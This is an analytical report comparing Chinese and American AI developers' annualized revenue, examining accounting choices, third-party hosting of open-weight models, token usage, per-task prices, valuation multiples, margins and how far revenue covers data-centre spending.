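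| Both net, Axios' 6–10% | 40 | 58.5–61.1 | 98.5–101.1 | 10.6–10.9% |
| Both net, fees in the S-1 | 40 | 54.2 | 94.2 | 11.4% |
| Both gross, April estimate | 48 | 65 | 113 | 9.5% |
| Both gross, scaled to August | 52.8 | 65 | 117.8 | 9.1% |

The published $105 billion lies between the net and gross totals because it combines Anthropic's gross figure with OpenAI's net one. Using the same method for both would move the ratio by about one percentage point, up or down. The choice of method matters more when comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. In April, Albergotti concluded that Anthropic had probably not yet overtaken OpenAI if both booked revenue gross. By August, Anthropic led on every basis in the table, by $12 billion to $25 billion.

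The gross figures for OpenAI have become harder to interpret. The Information reports that Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract, and that Microsoft no longer has to share 20% of its Azure sales of OpenAI models with OpenAI. The spring accounts describe that share as still in force, so the change probably came later. If it took effect before August, OpenAI's $40 billion may include nothing from those sales, and crediting OpenAI with their full price would make little sense because they bring it no money. The revision also ended Azure's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, so OpenAI may now have sales through other clouds that it books differently.

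The Decoder also reports that OpenAI annualizes its revenue by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, whereas GMT8 Press' insiders said it multiplies by 12. If The Decoder is right, the $40 billion already covers a full year and needs no upward correction for missing weeks.

The Chinese companies' figures may have similar inconsistencies. MiniMax, for example, sells companion apps, and app stores normally keep a share of the payments they handle. Reducing the Chinese total by 10% would lower the ratio by about one percentage point, which would cancel most of the effect of counting Anthropic's revenue on a net basis.

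### When another company runs the model

Customers have to buy Claude from Anthropic or one of its partners, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. Zhipu's open models are available from many hosts, which download the weights, run the models on their own or rented machines, and charge for tokens. The host sets the price and provides the service, so it records the full sale. Zhipu records nothing unless the host has agreed to pay it.

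This affects the Chinese figures more than the American ones. Fortune describes China as clearly ahead in open models, while most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's income comes from models that only they and their partners can sell.

The table shows how much $100 spent on a Chinese open model adds to the ARR of the seven Chinese companies, depending on who runs the model. None of this spending adds to the American total, because that includes only OpenAI and Anthropic.

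| Who runs the model | Host pays the developer nothing | Host pays the developer 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | $100 | — |
| Alibaba or ByteDance | $100 | $100, or $130 if both record the share |
| A Chinese cloud outside the seven, such as Tencent's | $0 | $30 |
| An American cloud | $0 | $30 |
| The customer, on its own computers | $0 | — |

A payment from a Chinese cloud to a Chinese developer doesn't change what China's AI industry earns. If Alibaba sells $100 worth of another Chinese developer's model and passes on $30, the two companies still have $100 between them. Such a revenue-sharing agreement could still matter a great deal to Moonshot or Zhipu. A payment from Amazon or Microsoft, however, would be new income for the industry.

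That reasoning applies to China as a whole but only partly to Rhodium's total. Tencent and Baidu are not among the seven companies, so a payment from Tencent to Zhipu would raise the total without bringing more money into China.

### What OpenRouter can show about hosting

Usage on the OpenRouter marketplace gives some idea of how much business goes to outside hosts. On 16 September, the day before Rhodium published its study, companies other than the developer served about 75% of the tokens OpenRouter's customers used from Zhipu's GLM-5 and about 70% of those from DeepSeek V4 Pro.

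These shares are good evidence that hosting other companies' models is a real business, and that customers don't insist on buying a model from its developer. The shares can change quickly, as Zhipu's share of GLM-5.3 Flash did, so a single day's figure may be unusually high or low.

The shares are much less informative about the developers' total sales. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that puts competing hosts side by side, and the data exclude companies that sign up directly with Zhipu, buy through Alibaba's cloud in China, or run the weights on their own computers. Zhipu's share of all GLM use could therefore be far higher than 25%, or lower if many companies run the models themselves.

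Token share is also an imperfect measure of revenue share. If outside hosts charge 20% less than Zhipu, those with 75% of the tokens receive about 71% of the revenue. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about sales outside OpenRouter.

### Moonshot's attempt to charge American clouds

In August, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to let them host Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in return for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds. China Economic Review (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing*, summarizes the original Reuters article, whose sources said the talks were at an early stage and might not lead to an agreement. They also said Moonshot had outlined similar terms for other major customers using the model, so large companies could not necessarily sell K3 for free even though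 its weights were public.

An agreement to host Kimi K3 would have been the first big one of its kind between a Chinese AI company and a major American cloud. People's Daily Online's *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026), a reprint from the state-run Global Times, still described it as a possibility on 1 September and mentioned continuing US political pressure on Chinese AI companies. The talks had no reported result by then, so Moonshot's $1 billion in Rhodium's comparison almost certainly includes nothing from them.

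If the three clouds sold K3 services at a pace of $1 billion a year and paid Moonshot the full 30%, its ARR would rise by $300 million, bringing the Chinese total to $11.0 billion and the ratio to 10.5%. Raising the ratio by one percentage point would take $3.5 billion a year in K3 sales on American clouds, three and a half times Moonshot's ARR. Some of those sales would probably replace purchases from Moonshot's own API, reducing the gain.

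Anthropic and Moonshot might keep similar amounts from cloud sales, even though Anthropic records the full price and Moonshot would receive only a 30% share. Suppose Amazon sells $100 worth of Claude and $100 worth of Kimi K3. Running Claude costs Anthropic about $35, based on Rhodium's estimate of its gross margin. Amazon takes half of the remaining $65, which leaves Anthropic with $32.50. Moonshot would receive $30 and would have no computing costs to pay if Amazon runs K3 at its own expense.

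If these were monthly sales, Anthropic's ARR would still rise by more than three times as much as Moonshot's. In this case, comparing ARR would make Claude look like a much better business for its developer, but the main difference is who pays for the computing. Both companies would have to pay for research and training out of what they keep.

### Counting the same payment twice

The one-tenth ratio leaves out the American cloud companies. Adding Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's AI revenue to that of OpenAI and Anthropic would count many payments more than once.

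If a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude, and Amazon keeps a $30 fee and charges Anthropic $35 for computing, Anthropic books $100 and Amazon books $65, for a combined $165. For a $100 sale of an OpenAI model on Azure under the earlier contract, Microsoft would book $100 and OpenAI $20, for a combined $120. In both cases the customer has paid only $100. To measure what customers spend, an analyst has to subtract the companies' payments to one another from their combined revenue.

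Computing bills are the largest of these payments. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that they came to 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $9.8 billion. If outside suppliers received all of it and recorded it as AI revenue, they and Anthropic would together report $26.8 billion for a quarter in which Anthropic's customers paid $17 billion.

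Some of this money comes from investors rather than customers. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $4.6 billion, so revenue covered little more than a third of its operating costs. Investors had to fund much of the rest, and Amazon and Google are among the largest. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036.

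Critics call such arrangements circular because Amazon can receive part of its investment in Anthropic back as cloud revenue. The investment can make a cloud provider's AI revenue overstate customer demand, but it does not inflate Anthropic's ARR, because money raised from shareholders is not revenue.

Double counting is a greater risk on the Chinese side of Rhodium's comparison, because ByteDance and Alibaba both develop models and run clouds. If either sells another developer's model at full price and pays that developer a share, both companies can include the same dollars in their figures. Alibaba's narrowly defined figure of $2.4 billion probably excludes most of the revenue from computing that other developers rent from it.

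Resale probably has a small effect. Suppose a tenth of ByteDance's and Alibaba's combined $6.4 billion came from models made by the other five companies, and 30% of that tenth was paid to those developers. The total would then count about $190 million twice, and removing it would lower the ratio from 10.2% to 10.0%. If ByteDance and Alibaba paid the developers nothing, there would be no double counting.

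### What Chinese labs earn and what Chinese models earn

A customer in Ohio who buys GLM-5 tokens from an American host is paying for a Chinese model, but the money may not reach any Chinese company. Chinese developers' revenue is therefore different from the total earned by everyone who sells access to their models. The $10.7 billion figure measures the developers' revenue for the seven companies it covers, though it may include some resale by ByteDance and Alibaba.

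Annual recurring revenue that excludes sales by outside hosts suits Rhodium Group's study, which examines how Chinese AI firms finance their operations. Zhipu can't use an American host's revenue to pay its staff or rent chips. But the same figure is a poor measure of how widely customers have adopted Chinese models.

No reliable total exists for what all sellers earn from the models, but the developers' shares on OpenRouter allow a rough illustration. If Zhipu made only 25% of all sales of its models and DeepSeek only 30%, and outside hosts charged the same prices, those hosts would earn about $4.8 billion a year from Zhipu's models and $1.2 billion from DeepSeek's. Adding these amounts to the $10.7 billion gives $16.7 billion.

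The American total should likewise include Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, which bring it to between $113 billion and $118 billion and the ratio to 14–15%. This estimate is probably too high for Zhipu and DeepSeek, whose direct customers are mostly absent from OpenRouter, and some of the outside hosts' sales may already be in Alibaba's or ByteDance's figures. But it includes no outside sales of Kimi or Qwen, and it assigns no value to models that companies download and run themselves.

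## What revenue says about use and prices

The Chinese developers' ARR understates how much people use their models, partly because of outside hosts and partly because of low prices, which affect every sale the developers make themselves. If Chinese models did as much paid work as American ones at a tenth of the price, their developers would earn a tenth of the revenue.

### Dividing revenue into use and price

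For any seller,

Revenue = paid use × average price

The same holds for ratios, so the one-tenth ratio is the product of a use ratio and a price ratio:

10.2% = (Chinese paid use ÷ American paid use) × (Chinese price ÷ American price)

Chinese companies' paid use is 102% of American paid use if they charge 10% of the American price, but only 20% if they charge half the American price. Paid use is use that earns the developer money, so it excludes free chatbots and models that other companies host without paying the developer.

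The formula can't predict what would happen if a Chinese company raised its prices tenfold, because customers would buy less. OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% on 30 July 2026. It now needs five times as much use of Luna to earn the same revenue from it.

### What a task costs

According to 虎嗅网, Rhodium's price comparison uses estimates from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and tracks what they cost. Most Chinese frontier models cost $0.04 to $0.50 per task, and the best few cost $0.50 to $1. The top Claude models cost $2 to $4, and the most expensive GPT models cost $1 to $2.

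A task here takes much more work than a chatbot question. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June as part of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests into one score. Three of the sets made up half the weight: professional work assignments in which the model can take up to 250 turns, jobs done in a computer terminal, and banking customer service. Cost per task is the weighted average cost of one item across all nine sets, whether or not the model gets it right.

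Models with the same price per token can differ in cost per task because they use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Zhipu charges the same for GLM-5.2 as for its predecessor, GLM-5.1, including $4.40 per million output tokens. But Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 used about 43,000 output tokens per task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. The extra tokens add about 7 cents to each task. The cost also includes the text that the model reads, some of which is discounted because the model has processed it before.

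Token prices alone can therefore exaggerate the gap. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, which costs $25, about 89 times as much. In June, Opus 4.8 cost about 45 times as much per task as DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro. Both comparisons pair a cheap Chinese model with an expensive American one, and other pairs give very different results. The table uses the June estimates for V4 Pro and Opus 4.8 and Artificial Analysis's (2026) July estimates for the other models.

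| Model | Developer | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.21 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $2.75 |

These estimates are not very stable. GLM-5.2 cost about $0.46 per task in June, 44% more than in July. Artificial Analysis changed its method on 30 July, which raised the estimates slightly, and replaced several of the tests in October. Costs per task from the summer are therefore not comparable with those from November.

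### Price rises and cheaper models

Rhodium's revenue ranges already reflect recent price rises in China. Most Chinese AI labs and cloud companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, had raised prices since the start of 2026.

But the price of a given level of quality kept falling. On 31 July DeepSeek released an improved V4 Flash that scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, ten points more than the previous version, according to Artificial Analysis. It was priced at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, with the output price almost unchanged (Willison, 2026). Customers could now use Flash for some of the work that had previously needed a more expensive model.

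American companies were cutting prices too. Besides the 80% cut for Luna, OpenAI reduced the price of its mid-range model Terra by 20% and temporarily took more than 20% off Sol in August, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). If Luna still used as many tokens per task, its cost per task fell from $0.21 to about $0.04, the bottom of the Chinese range. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in November Meta's Muse Ember matched the score of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task. The large difference in Rhodium's figures is between ordinary Chinese models and the most expensive American ones, and there may be hardly any difference left between Chinese models and the cheapest American ones.

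### How much of the revenue gap prices explain

The next table applies the formula to several possible price ratios. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank UBS that Chinese API prices are typically 10% to 20% of foreign ones. The other two rows compare Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 and with GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column uses the 13.6% ratio for business sales instead of the 10.2% ratio for all revenue, because cost per task mostly concerns API customers.

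| Price comparison | Chinese price ÷ American price | Implied use, all revenue | Implied use, business sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, low end | 10% | 102% | 136% |
| UBS, high end | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 | 34% | 30% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 11% | 15% |

So the same revenue could mean that Chinese developers do more paid work for businesses than OpenAI and Anthropic, or about a seventh as much. It depends on the average price customers pay, which depends on which models they choose.

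If an American company sells 90 tasks at $0.20 each and 10 on its best-known model at $3 each, its average price is $0.48 per task. A Chinese company that charges $0.27, the middle of Rhodium's main range, charges about one-eleventh of the best-known model's price but 56% of the American company's average. With a tenth of the American company's revenue, it would be doing about 18% as much paid work.

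None of the companies publishes its average price per task. Anthropic's revenue probably comes mostly from expensive models, which would put the price ratio nearer the top of the table, while OpenAI's cheaper models move it toward the bottom. Price probably accounts for much but not all of the gap in business sales. Low API prices don't explain the wider consumer gap, since the main Chinese chatbots are free for most users.

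### Counting tokens

Token counts measure use directly, and by that measure China's AI use looks very large. China's National Data Administration announced in March 2026 that the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Yang's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* collects figures for three American companies. The table adds ByteDance's March count from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

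| Count | Tokens a day, trillion | Period |
|---|---|---|
| China, official total | 140 | March 2026 |
| ByteDance | over 120 | March 2026 |
| ByteDance | 180 | June 2026 |
| Google, API only | about 14 | October–December 2025 |
| OpenAI, API only | about 8.6 | October 2025 |
| Microsoft | over 2.8 | first half of 2025 |

ByteDance's 180 trillion is more than the official national total because ByteDance's figure is from June and the national one is from March. ByteDance's volume grew by half between those months. If the combined use of all other Chinese companies had stayed at its March level of 20 trillion, the national total for June would have been about 200 trillion.

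The American figures are only partly comparable with the Chinese ones. They are at least three months older, and use was multiplying at the time. The Google and OpenAI counts leave out chats in Gemini and ChatGPT, whereas ByteDance's count includes Doubao and its other apps. There is no figure for Anthropic, which earns 62% of the American revenue.

The size of a token varies because models divide text in different ways. Yang points out that a single generated video can use tens of millions of tokens, and considers video the main driver of ByteDance's token volume. A company that moves from text to video can multiply its token count without gaining a customer. Badly designed software also raises the count by calling a model more often than necessary.

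ByteDance earns little per token. Its $4 billion ARR is $11 million a day, or about 6 cents per million tokens at June's volume. In October 2025, the 30% of OpenAI's revenue that did not come from consumers was about $10.7 million a day, or at most $1.24 per million API tokens. ByteDance was earning about the same amount a day from 21 times as many tokens.

Most of ByteDance's tokens probably had no outside buyer, though. According to 虎嗅网, ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine, accounts for 49.5% of the tokens sold through China's public clouds. If that share held in March and all 20 trillion of the other companies' tokens were public-cloud sales, Volcano Engine sold about 20 trillion, a sixth of ByteDance's total. Applying the same fraction to June gives 30 trillion paid tokens a day and a price of about 37 cents per million, or 30% of OpenAI's figure. This rough estimate brings ByteDance's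 price much closer to OpenAI's. China's national token count is weak evidence about paid demand because most of it is probably ByteDance's free or internal use.

### OpenRouter's tokens and Ramp's businesses

OpenRouter's data avoid some of these problems because the marketplace counts Chinese and American models side by side, and most of its users are outside China. In the week of 3–9 August, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens and American models processed 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times. Chinese models therefore accounted for 79% of the combined total.

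These totals may leave out many American tokens. For the week that began on 30 March, Yang reports 12.96 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 3.03 trillion for American ones, out of 27 trillion on the whole platform. The other 11 trillion are too many to come only from models from other countries, so the totals probably include only the models near the top of the ranking. If the other 11 trillion were all American, American models would have led that week with 14 trillion.

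The Chinese share is less uncertain in the August figures. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* puts OpenRouter's volume at about 250 trillion tokens a month, or roughly 57 trillion a week. Even if every uncounted token had gone to an American model, the Chinese share would have been about 60%.

Price affects how much models are used on OpenRouter. The number of tokens processed by American models more than doubled in the week of 3–9 August, just after OpenAI cut Luna's price, although the count doesn't show which models caused the rise. Sinolytics attributes an earlier jump of about 150% in weekly volume to free offers from Tencent and the US chipmaker Nvidia. Hy3, which Tencent had offered for free, processed 8.94 trillion tokens in the August week, about a quarter of the total for Chinese models. If the offer was still running, Tencent earned no revenue from those tokens.

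The paid tokens don't bring in much revenue either. DeepSeek's improved V4 Flash was the most used model that week, with 9.39 trillion tokens. If all of them were billed at the model's output price, its highest rate, they would have brought in $2.5 million, while Anthropic was earning about $1.25 billion a week.

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. It takes a fee of roughly 5% on what customers spend, and Sacra estimated OpenRouter's annualized revenue at $140 million in July. Its customers were therefore spending about $2.8 billion a year, or 93 cents per million tokens. Their spending equals 2.4% of Rhodium's combined Chinese and American total of $115.7 billion. Even if every OpenRouter customer switched to Chinese models, the one-tenth ratio would not change much.

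Few American businesses use such platforms. Ramp's spending data show that 6.1% of those that paid for AI in July did, up from 4.5% in January. Of all the businesses Ramp tracks, including those that buy no AI, 42.4% paid Anthropic and 39.5% paid OpenAI in June.

Global Times cites a People's Daily claim that seems to contradict this. According to the claim, which relies on an industry platform, Chinese models account for more than 30% of the tokens that US companies use each week, with a peak of 46%. Both findings can be true if the 30% describes only companies on that platform, because a small group of heavy users can produce a large share of its tokens while the typical company has never tried a Chinese model.

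Ramp's measure can both overstate and understate the use of Chinese models. The platforms also sell American models, so some of the 6.1% may not use Chinese ones. But Ramp would miss a Chinese model that a company reaches through Amazon's cloud, runs on its own computers or uses inside another product such as Cursor. Airbnb, often cited as having switched to Chinese models, told CNBC that its use of Chinese open-weight models was "limited" and that it ran mainly on American models, according to Sinolytics.

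### Are Chinese models worse?

The one-tenth ratio could mean that Chinese companies earn less because customers prefer American products. Some evidence at the top of the market supports this. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with planned open weights, had 46.

A modest difference in quality can justify a large difference in price, because the model is often a small part of what a task costs. Suppose checking each attempt takes $5 of a worker's time. If a model costs $0.04 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs the customer $10.08 on average. That falls to $9.04 with a model that succeeds three-quarters of the time, even at $1.78 per attempt, about 45 times the price.

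This argument applies only to difficult tasks. If both models succeed almost every time, the customer has no reason to pay more. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) says most corporate AI work does not need the smartest model. In ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), a North Carolina executive who uses DeepSeek to find business leads told the Associated Press that more than 90% of users could do without Anthropic's best models.

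The quality gap also changes far more than the revenue gap. In July, Kimi K3 was within three points of the leading American model. By October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one was 12 points, partly because of new American releases and perhaps also because Artificial Analysis had switched to harder tests. In August, Rhodium Group rated China "at parity" with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but it rated the G7 group dominant in cloud infrastructure and digital applications, which are closer to where customers pay.

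### Unwilling customers and a price war

Another explanation is the Chinese market itself. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese software and cloud customers are reluctant to pay and suppliers are quick to undercut one another, habits that AI companies have inherited. Cheng similarly argues that Anthropic benefits from selling in North America. Chinese customers' reluctance to pay would also help explain why Moonshot, MiniMax and Kling earn most of their money abroad.

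Lower production costs make a price war easier to sustain. Li (2026), in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, reports that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train. A developer that spends less on training can recover that money while charging lower prices. DeepSeek reportedly keeps 83% of its API revenue after paying to run its models, so its low prices don't come from selling at a loss.

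MacroMicro, a financial data site, adds that electricity in China's western computing hubs costs 40% to 60% less than in the United States, and that many Chinese models activate only 3% to 5% of their parameters for each token. Electricity can explain only part of the difference. If it made up 30% of the cost of running a model, halving its price would cut the total by 15%. Activating fewer parameters saves much more, but Zhao notes that developers outside China use the technique too.

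A price war can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese company Moonshot charged almost as much per task for Kimi K3, a model close to the best, as OpenAI charged for Sol.

### Adoption before revenue

Chinese developers may also have accepted low revenue to spread their models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) argues that open weights and low prices have created a feedback loop in which more people adopt the models, their work improves them, and the improvements attract more users. Developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. Huxiu similarly argues that American labs keep most of the value of their models as revenue, while Chinese labs leave part of it with developers, cloud providers and app makers.

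This is a plausible business plan for Alibaba, since people who adopt Qwen may rent Alibaba's cloud services. It is harder for Moonshot or DeepSeek, which have no large cloud business. Moonshot's attempt to charge American cloud providers for K3 suggests that it wants more of the revenue now.

It is also difficult to tell whether a company charges low prices by choice, since one that would struggle to charge more can describe them as an investment in adoption. A shortage of computing power also limits revenue, however good or popular a model is. Some Chinese companies, such as Moonshot when it stopped taking new subscribers, could not have served many more customers.

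### What would separate these explanations

The most useful test would be a price rise on an unchanged model. If customers stay, the developer was charging less than it could have, which supports the adoption-first reading. If they move to another cheap Chinese model, competition was holding the price down. If they move to an American model, the low price was compensating for a weaker product. Zhipu comes close to this test. Its ARR rose about 22-fold between January and August while it was raising prices, but it also released a much better model in those months.

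Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost the same per task in July and scored within a few points of each other. If businesses with access to both overwhelmingly chose Sol, they must have valued something besides price and test scores, such as reliability, support or an American supplier. Sales data for the two models on the same marketplace would show such a preference better than national revenue totals.

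An analyst would need each company's paid tasks and average price, separately for China and abroad, to judge Chinese customers' willingness to pay. Zhao recommends watching renewals, overseas revenue and whether the cost of a useful task keeps falling. If the companies plan to build adoption first and revenue later, income per user should eventually rise as free users subscribe and outside hosts begin to pay. The price rises so far in 2026 are compatible with that plan, but also with a shortage of computing power.

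### Why revenue ranks neither capability nor benefit

Even within the United States, ARR is a poor guide to which company has the better model. Anthropic's ARR in Rhodium's comparison was 63% higher than OpenAI's, yet their best models were one point apart in October. OpenAI's price cut could reduce its revenue from Luna by up to 80% without making the model worse.

ARR also measures what customers pay, which can be far less than what they gain. Suppose an AI model saves an accountant $5 worth of work on each task. If the developer charges $3 per task, the accountant gains $2 and the developer's revenue rises by $3. If the developer charges $0.30, the accountant gains $4.70, more than twice as much, but revenue rises by only a tenth as much.

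## Revenue set against valuations and spending

Rhodium Group divided companies' valuations by their ARR to show what investors pay for each dollar of recurring revenue. Chinese developers looked expensive by this measure. Rhodium also compared the Chinese companies' total ARR with planned spending on data centres and chips, and found that revenue from customers could cover little of it.

### What investors pay for a dollar of ARR

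A *valuation multiple* is a company's valuation divided by its ARR. A high multiple usually means investors expect fast growth.

凤凰网 lists five multiples from Rhodium's study. The table compares them with valuations from 钛媒体 and China Money Network, except for Zhipu, whose valuation in the table is its ARR multiplied by 46.

| Company | Rhodium's multiple | Valuation, $ billion | ARR that would give this multiple, $ billion | ARR in Rhodium's comparison, $ billion | Multiple on that ARR |
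|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21 | 965 | 46 | 65 | 15 |
| OpenAI | 34 | 852 | 25 | 40 | 21 |
| Zhipu | 46 | 74 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 46 |
| Moonshot AI | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 |
| DeepSeek | 163 | 74 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 148 |

The American multiples don't match the ARR figures in Rhodium's comparison. OpenAI's multiple of 34 implies an ARR of about $25 billion, its level in March, when it completed the funding round that valued it at $852 billion. Anthropic's multiple of 21 implies $46 billion, which is compatible with a venture investor's statement, quoted by Global Neighbours in May, that its ARR had exceeded $40 billion. Rhodium probably divided each American valuation by the ARR at the time of the funding round.

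That is a sensible way to measure what investors paid, because they knew that month's revenue when they agreed on the price. But applying the multiples to the August revenue figures gives the wrong valuations. For OpenAI, multiplying $40 billion by 34 gives $1.36 trillion, about 50% more than the valuation investors agreed to in March.

DeepSeek's valuation multiple of 163 is consistent with an ARR of about $450 million, the middle of the range reported in July. With the later estimate of $1 billion, the multiple falls to 74. DeepSeek's ARR is so small that adding half a billion dollars roughly halves its multiple, while the same amount would lower Anthropic's by only about 0.1.

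Zhipu's multiple fell because its share price did. On 25 September its market value was HK$308.9 billion, or about $40 billion, 25 times the same $1.6 billion of ARR. Zhipu had sold new shares at HK$1,588 in July and HK$714 in September, so Rhodium probably used a price from before the September sale. By 27 October the multiple had fallen to 18.9, according to Huxiu's *从Anthropic招股书，再看智谱和MiniMax的增长、估值和长期叙事* (2026). In May, the venture investor quoted by Global Neighbours had put both Zhipu and MiniMax at more than 100 times ARR, though their ARR was much smaller then.

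The investment bank Jefferies also became more cautious in September. It raised its revenue forecasts for Zhipu but cut the multiple it applies to the API business's expected ARR from 50 to 30, 钛媒体 reports. At the lower multiple, expected ARR would have to rise by two-thirds for that business to keep the same valuation.

The next table uses valuations from September and October for every company. The American valuations are possible prices that the press reported for OpenAI's next funding round and Anthropic's share sale.

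| Company | Valuation, $ billion | ARR, $ billion | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 12.3 | 0.8 | 15 |
| Zhipu | 39.6 | 1.6 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 1,200 | 40 | 30 |
| Anthropic | 1,500–2,000 | 65 | 23–31 |
| Moonshot AI | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| DeepSeek | 74 | 1.0 | 74 |

By this measure, investors paid more per dollar of ARR for Moonshot and DeepSeek than for the American companies, but not for Zhipu or MiniMax. Moonshot and DeepSeek were still private, so their valuations came from occasional negotiations rather than daily trading, as Zhipu's and MiniMax's do. 虎嗅网 explains that private investors accept a high price for Moonshot because of what its shares might fetch in a listing. At Zhipu's September multiple, Moonshot would be worth $25 billion, half of what those investors assumed.

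### Why a high multiple helps a company with little revenue

Multiples matter for paying the bills because they determine how much of itself a company has to sell:

Money raised = stake sold × multiple × ARR

Moonshot planned to raise about $3 billion in Hong Kong at a valuation of around $50 billion, according to Huxiu. It would be selling 6% of the company for three times its ARR. If it were valued at 25 times ARR, it would have to sell 12% to raise the same amount, and at Anthropic's multiple of 15 it would have to sell 20%.

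High multiples therefore partly make up for low revenue, but they can fall quickly. At September's share price, Zhipu had to sell 2.2 times as many shares as in July to raise the same sum.

### What is left after running the models

A developer's gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service, which is mostly computing. According to 凤凰网, Rhodium's estimates cover July for DeepSeek and the first half of 2026 for Zhipu and MiniMax. OpenAI's 39% is a press figure for the first quarter, cited by 虎嗅网.

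| Company | Gross margin | ARR, $ billion | Yearly gross profit at that pace, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 65% | 65 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek | about 45% | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| OpenAI | 39% | 40 | 15.6 |
| Zhipu | about 26% | 1.6 | 0.42 |
| MiniMax | about 18% | 0.8 | 0.14 |

Anthropic earns 65 cents of gross profit per dollar of ARR, and MiniMax earns 18. The two American companies together earn 55 cents per dollar, and the three Chinese companies earn 27. If all seven Chinese companies in Rhodium's comparison earned 27 cents, their gross profit would be $2.9 billion a year, about 5% of the American companies' $57.9 billion, even though their ARR is about one-tenth of the American total.

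ByteDance's and Alibaba's margins on their models could change that result considerably, because the two companies have most of the Chinese ARR. Nobody outside the companies knows those margins. If both were 50%, the ratio would be about 7.5%.

Margins at the two listed Chinese developers have been falling. 虎嗅网 reports 2025 margins of 41% for Zhipu and 25% for MiniMax. Zhipu's margin fell because API sales replaced installation work, on which the first-half accounts imply a margin of roughly 38%. The fall doesn't mean that running its models has become less efficient, since its API margin improved from below zero to 24.6%.

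DeepSeek keeps 83% of its API revenue but only 45% of its total revenue, probably because of the cost of running its free chatbot.

Gross profit also has to pay for research, including training the next model. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's gross profit of $20.8 million covered 7% of the $296.9 million it spent on research and development, while Zhipu's covered 12%. With revenue at August's pace and unchanged margins, Zhipu's gross profit would cover about 62% of research spending at the first-half rate, and MiniMax's would cover 24%. But research spending won't stay at that rate. MiniMax's had more than doubled in a year, and Huxiu points out that a successful model increases the pressure to start training its successor.

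Anthropic was much closer than Zhipu to supporting itself. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half, according to Huxiu's summary of the S-1, although it recorded an operating loss of $0.7 billion. Zhipu's operations used a net 3.37 billion yuan (about $500 million) in cash, on revenue of 954 million yuan.

### How much of the spending revenue covers

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Stan reports that revenue from the Chinese AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's AI capex. The calculation is

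$10.7 billion ÷ $139 billion = 7.7%

The companies in the spending total only partly overlap with those in the revenue total, although Stan's article describes the $139 billion as the spending of 13 companies and the revenue as that of "their AI labs". Of the seven developers with ARR in Rhodium's comparison, only Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax are among the 13, and they have $4.8 billion of the $10.7 billion. Rhodium Group also calls ByteDance the largest contributor to this year's increase in capex, although ByteDance isn't on its list of surveyed companies. If the spending total includes ByteDance, the ARR of the companies it covers is $8.8 billion, or 6.3% of their spending, compared with 3.5% without ByteDance's revenue.

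Much of the spending also brings in revenue that the ARR total leaves out. China Mobile and Huawei build data centres to rent out, and Alibaba's $2.4 billion figure excludes some of the AI services it sells through its cloud. Counting Alibaba's revenue from all AI-related products would raise coverage from 7.7% to about 11%.

ARR also annualizes a pace reached in the summer, whereas the $139 billion is spending for a whole calendar year. The Chinese companies' revenue over the previous twelve months was roughly estimated at $4.4 billion to $5.6 billion, or 3–4% of the spending. But a data centre lasts longer than a year. If the assets lasted five years on average, a year's share of their cost would be about $28 billion, and the ARR would cover 38% of that.

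Revenue also overstates the cash available for investment. Using the estimated gross profit of $2.9 billion instead of ARR lowers coverage to 2.1%, and that profit would have to pay for research and staff first.

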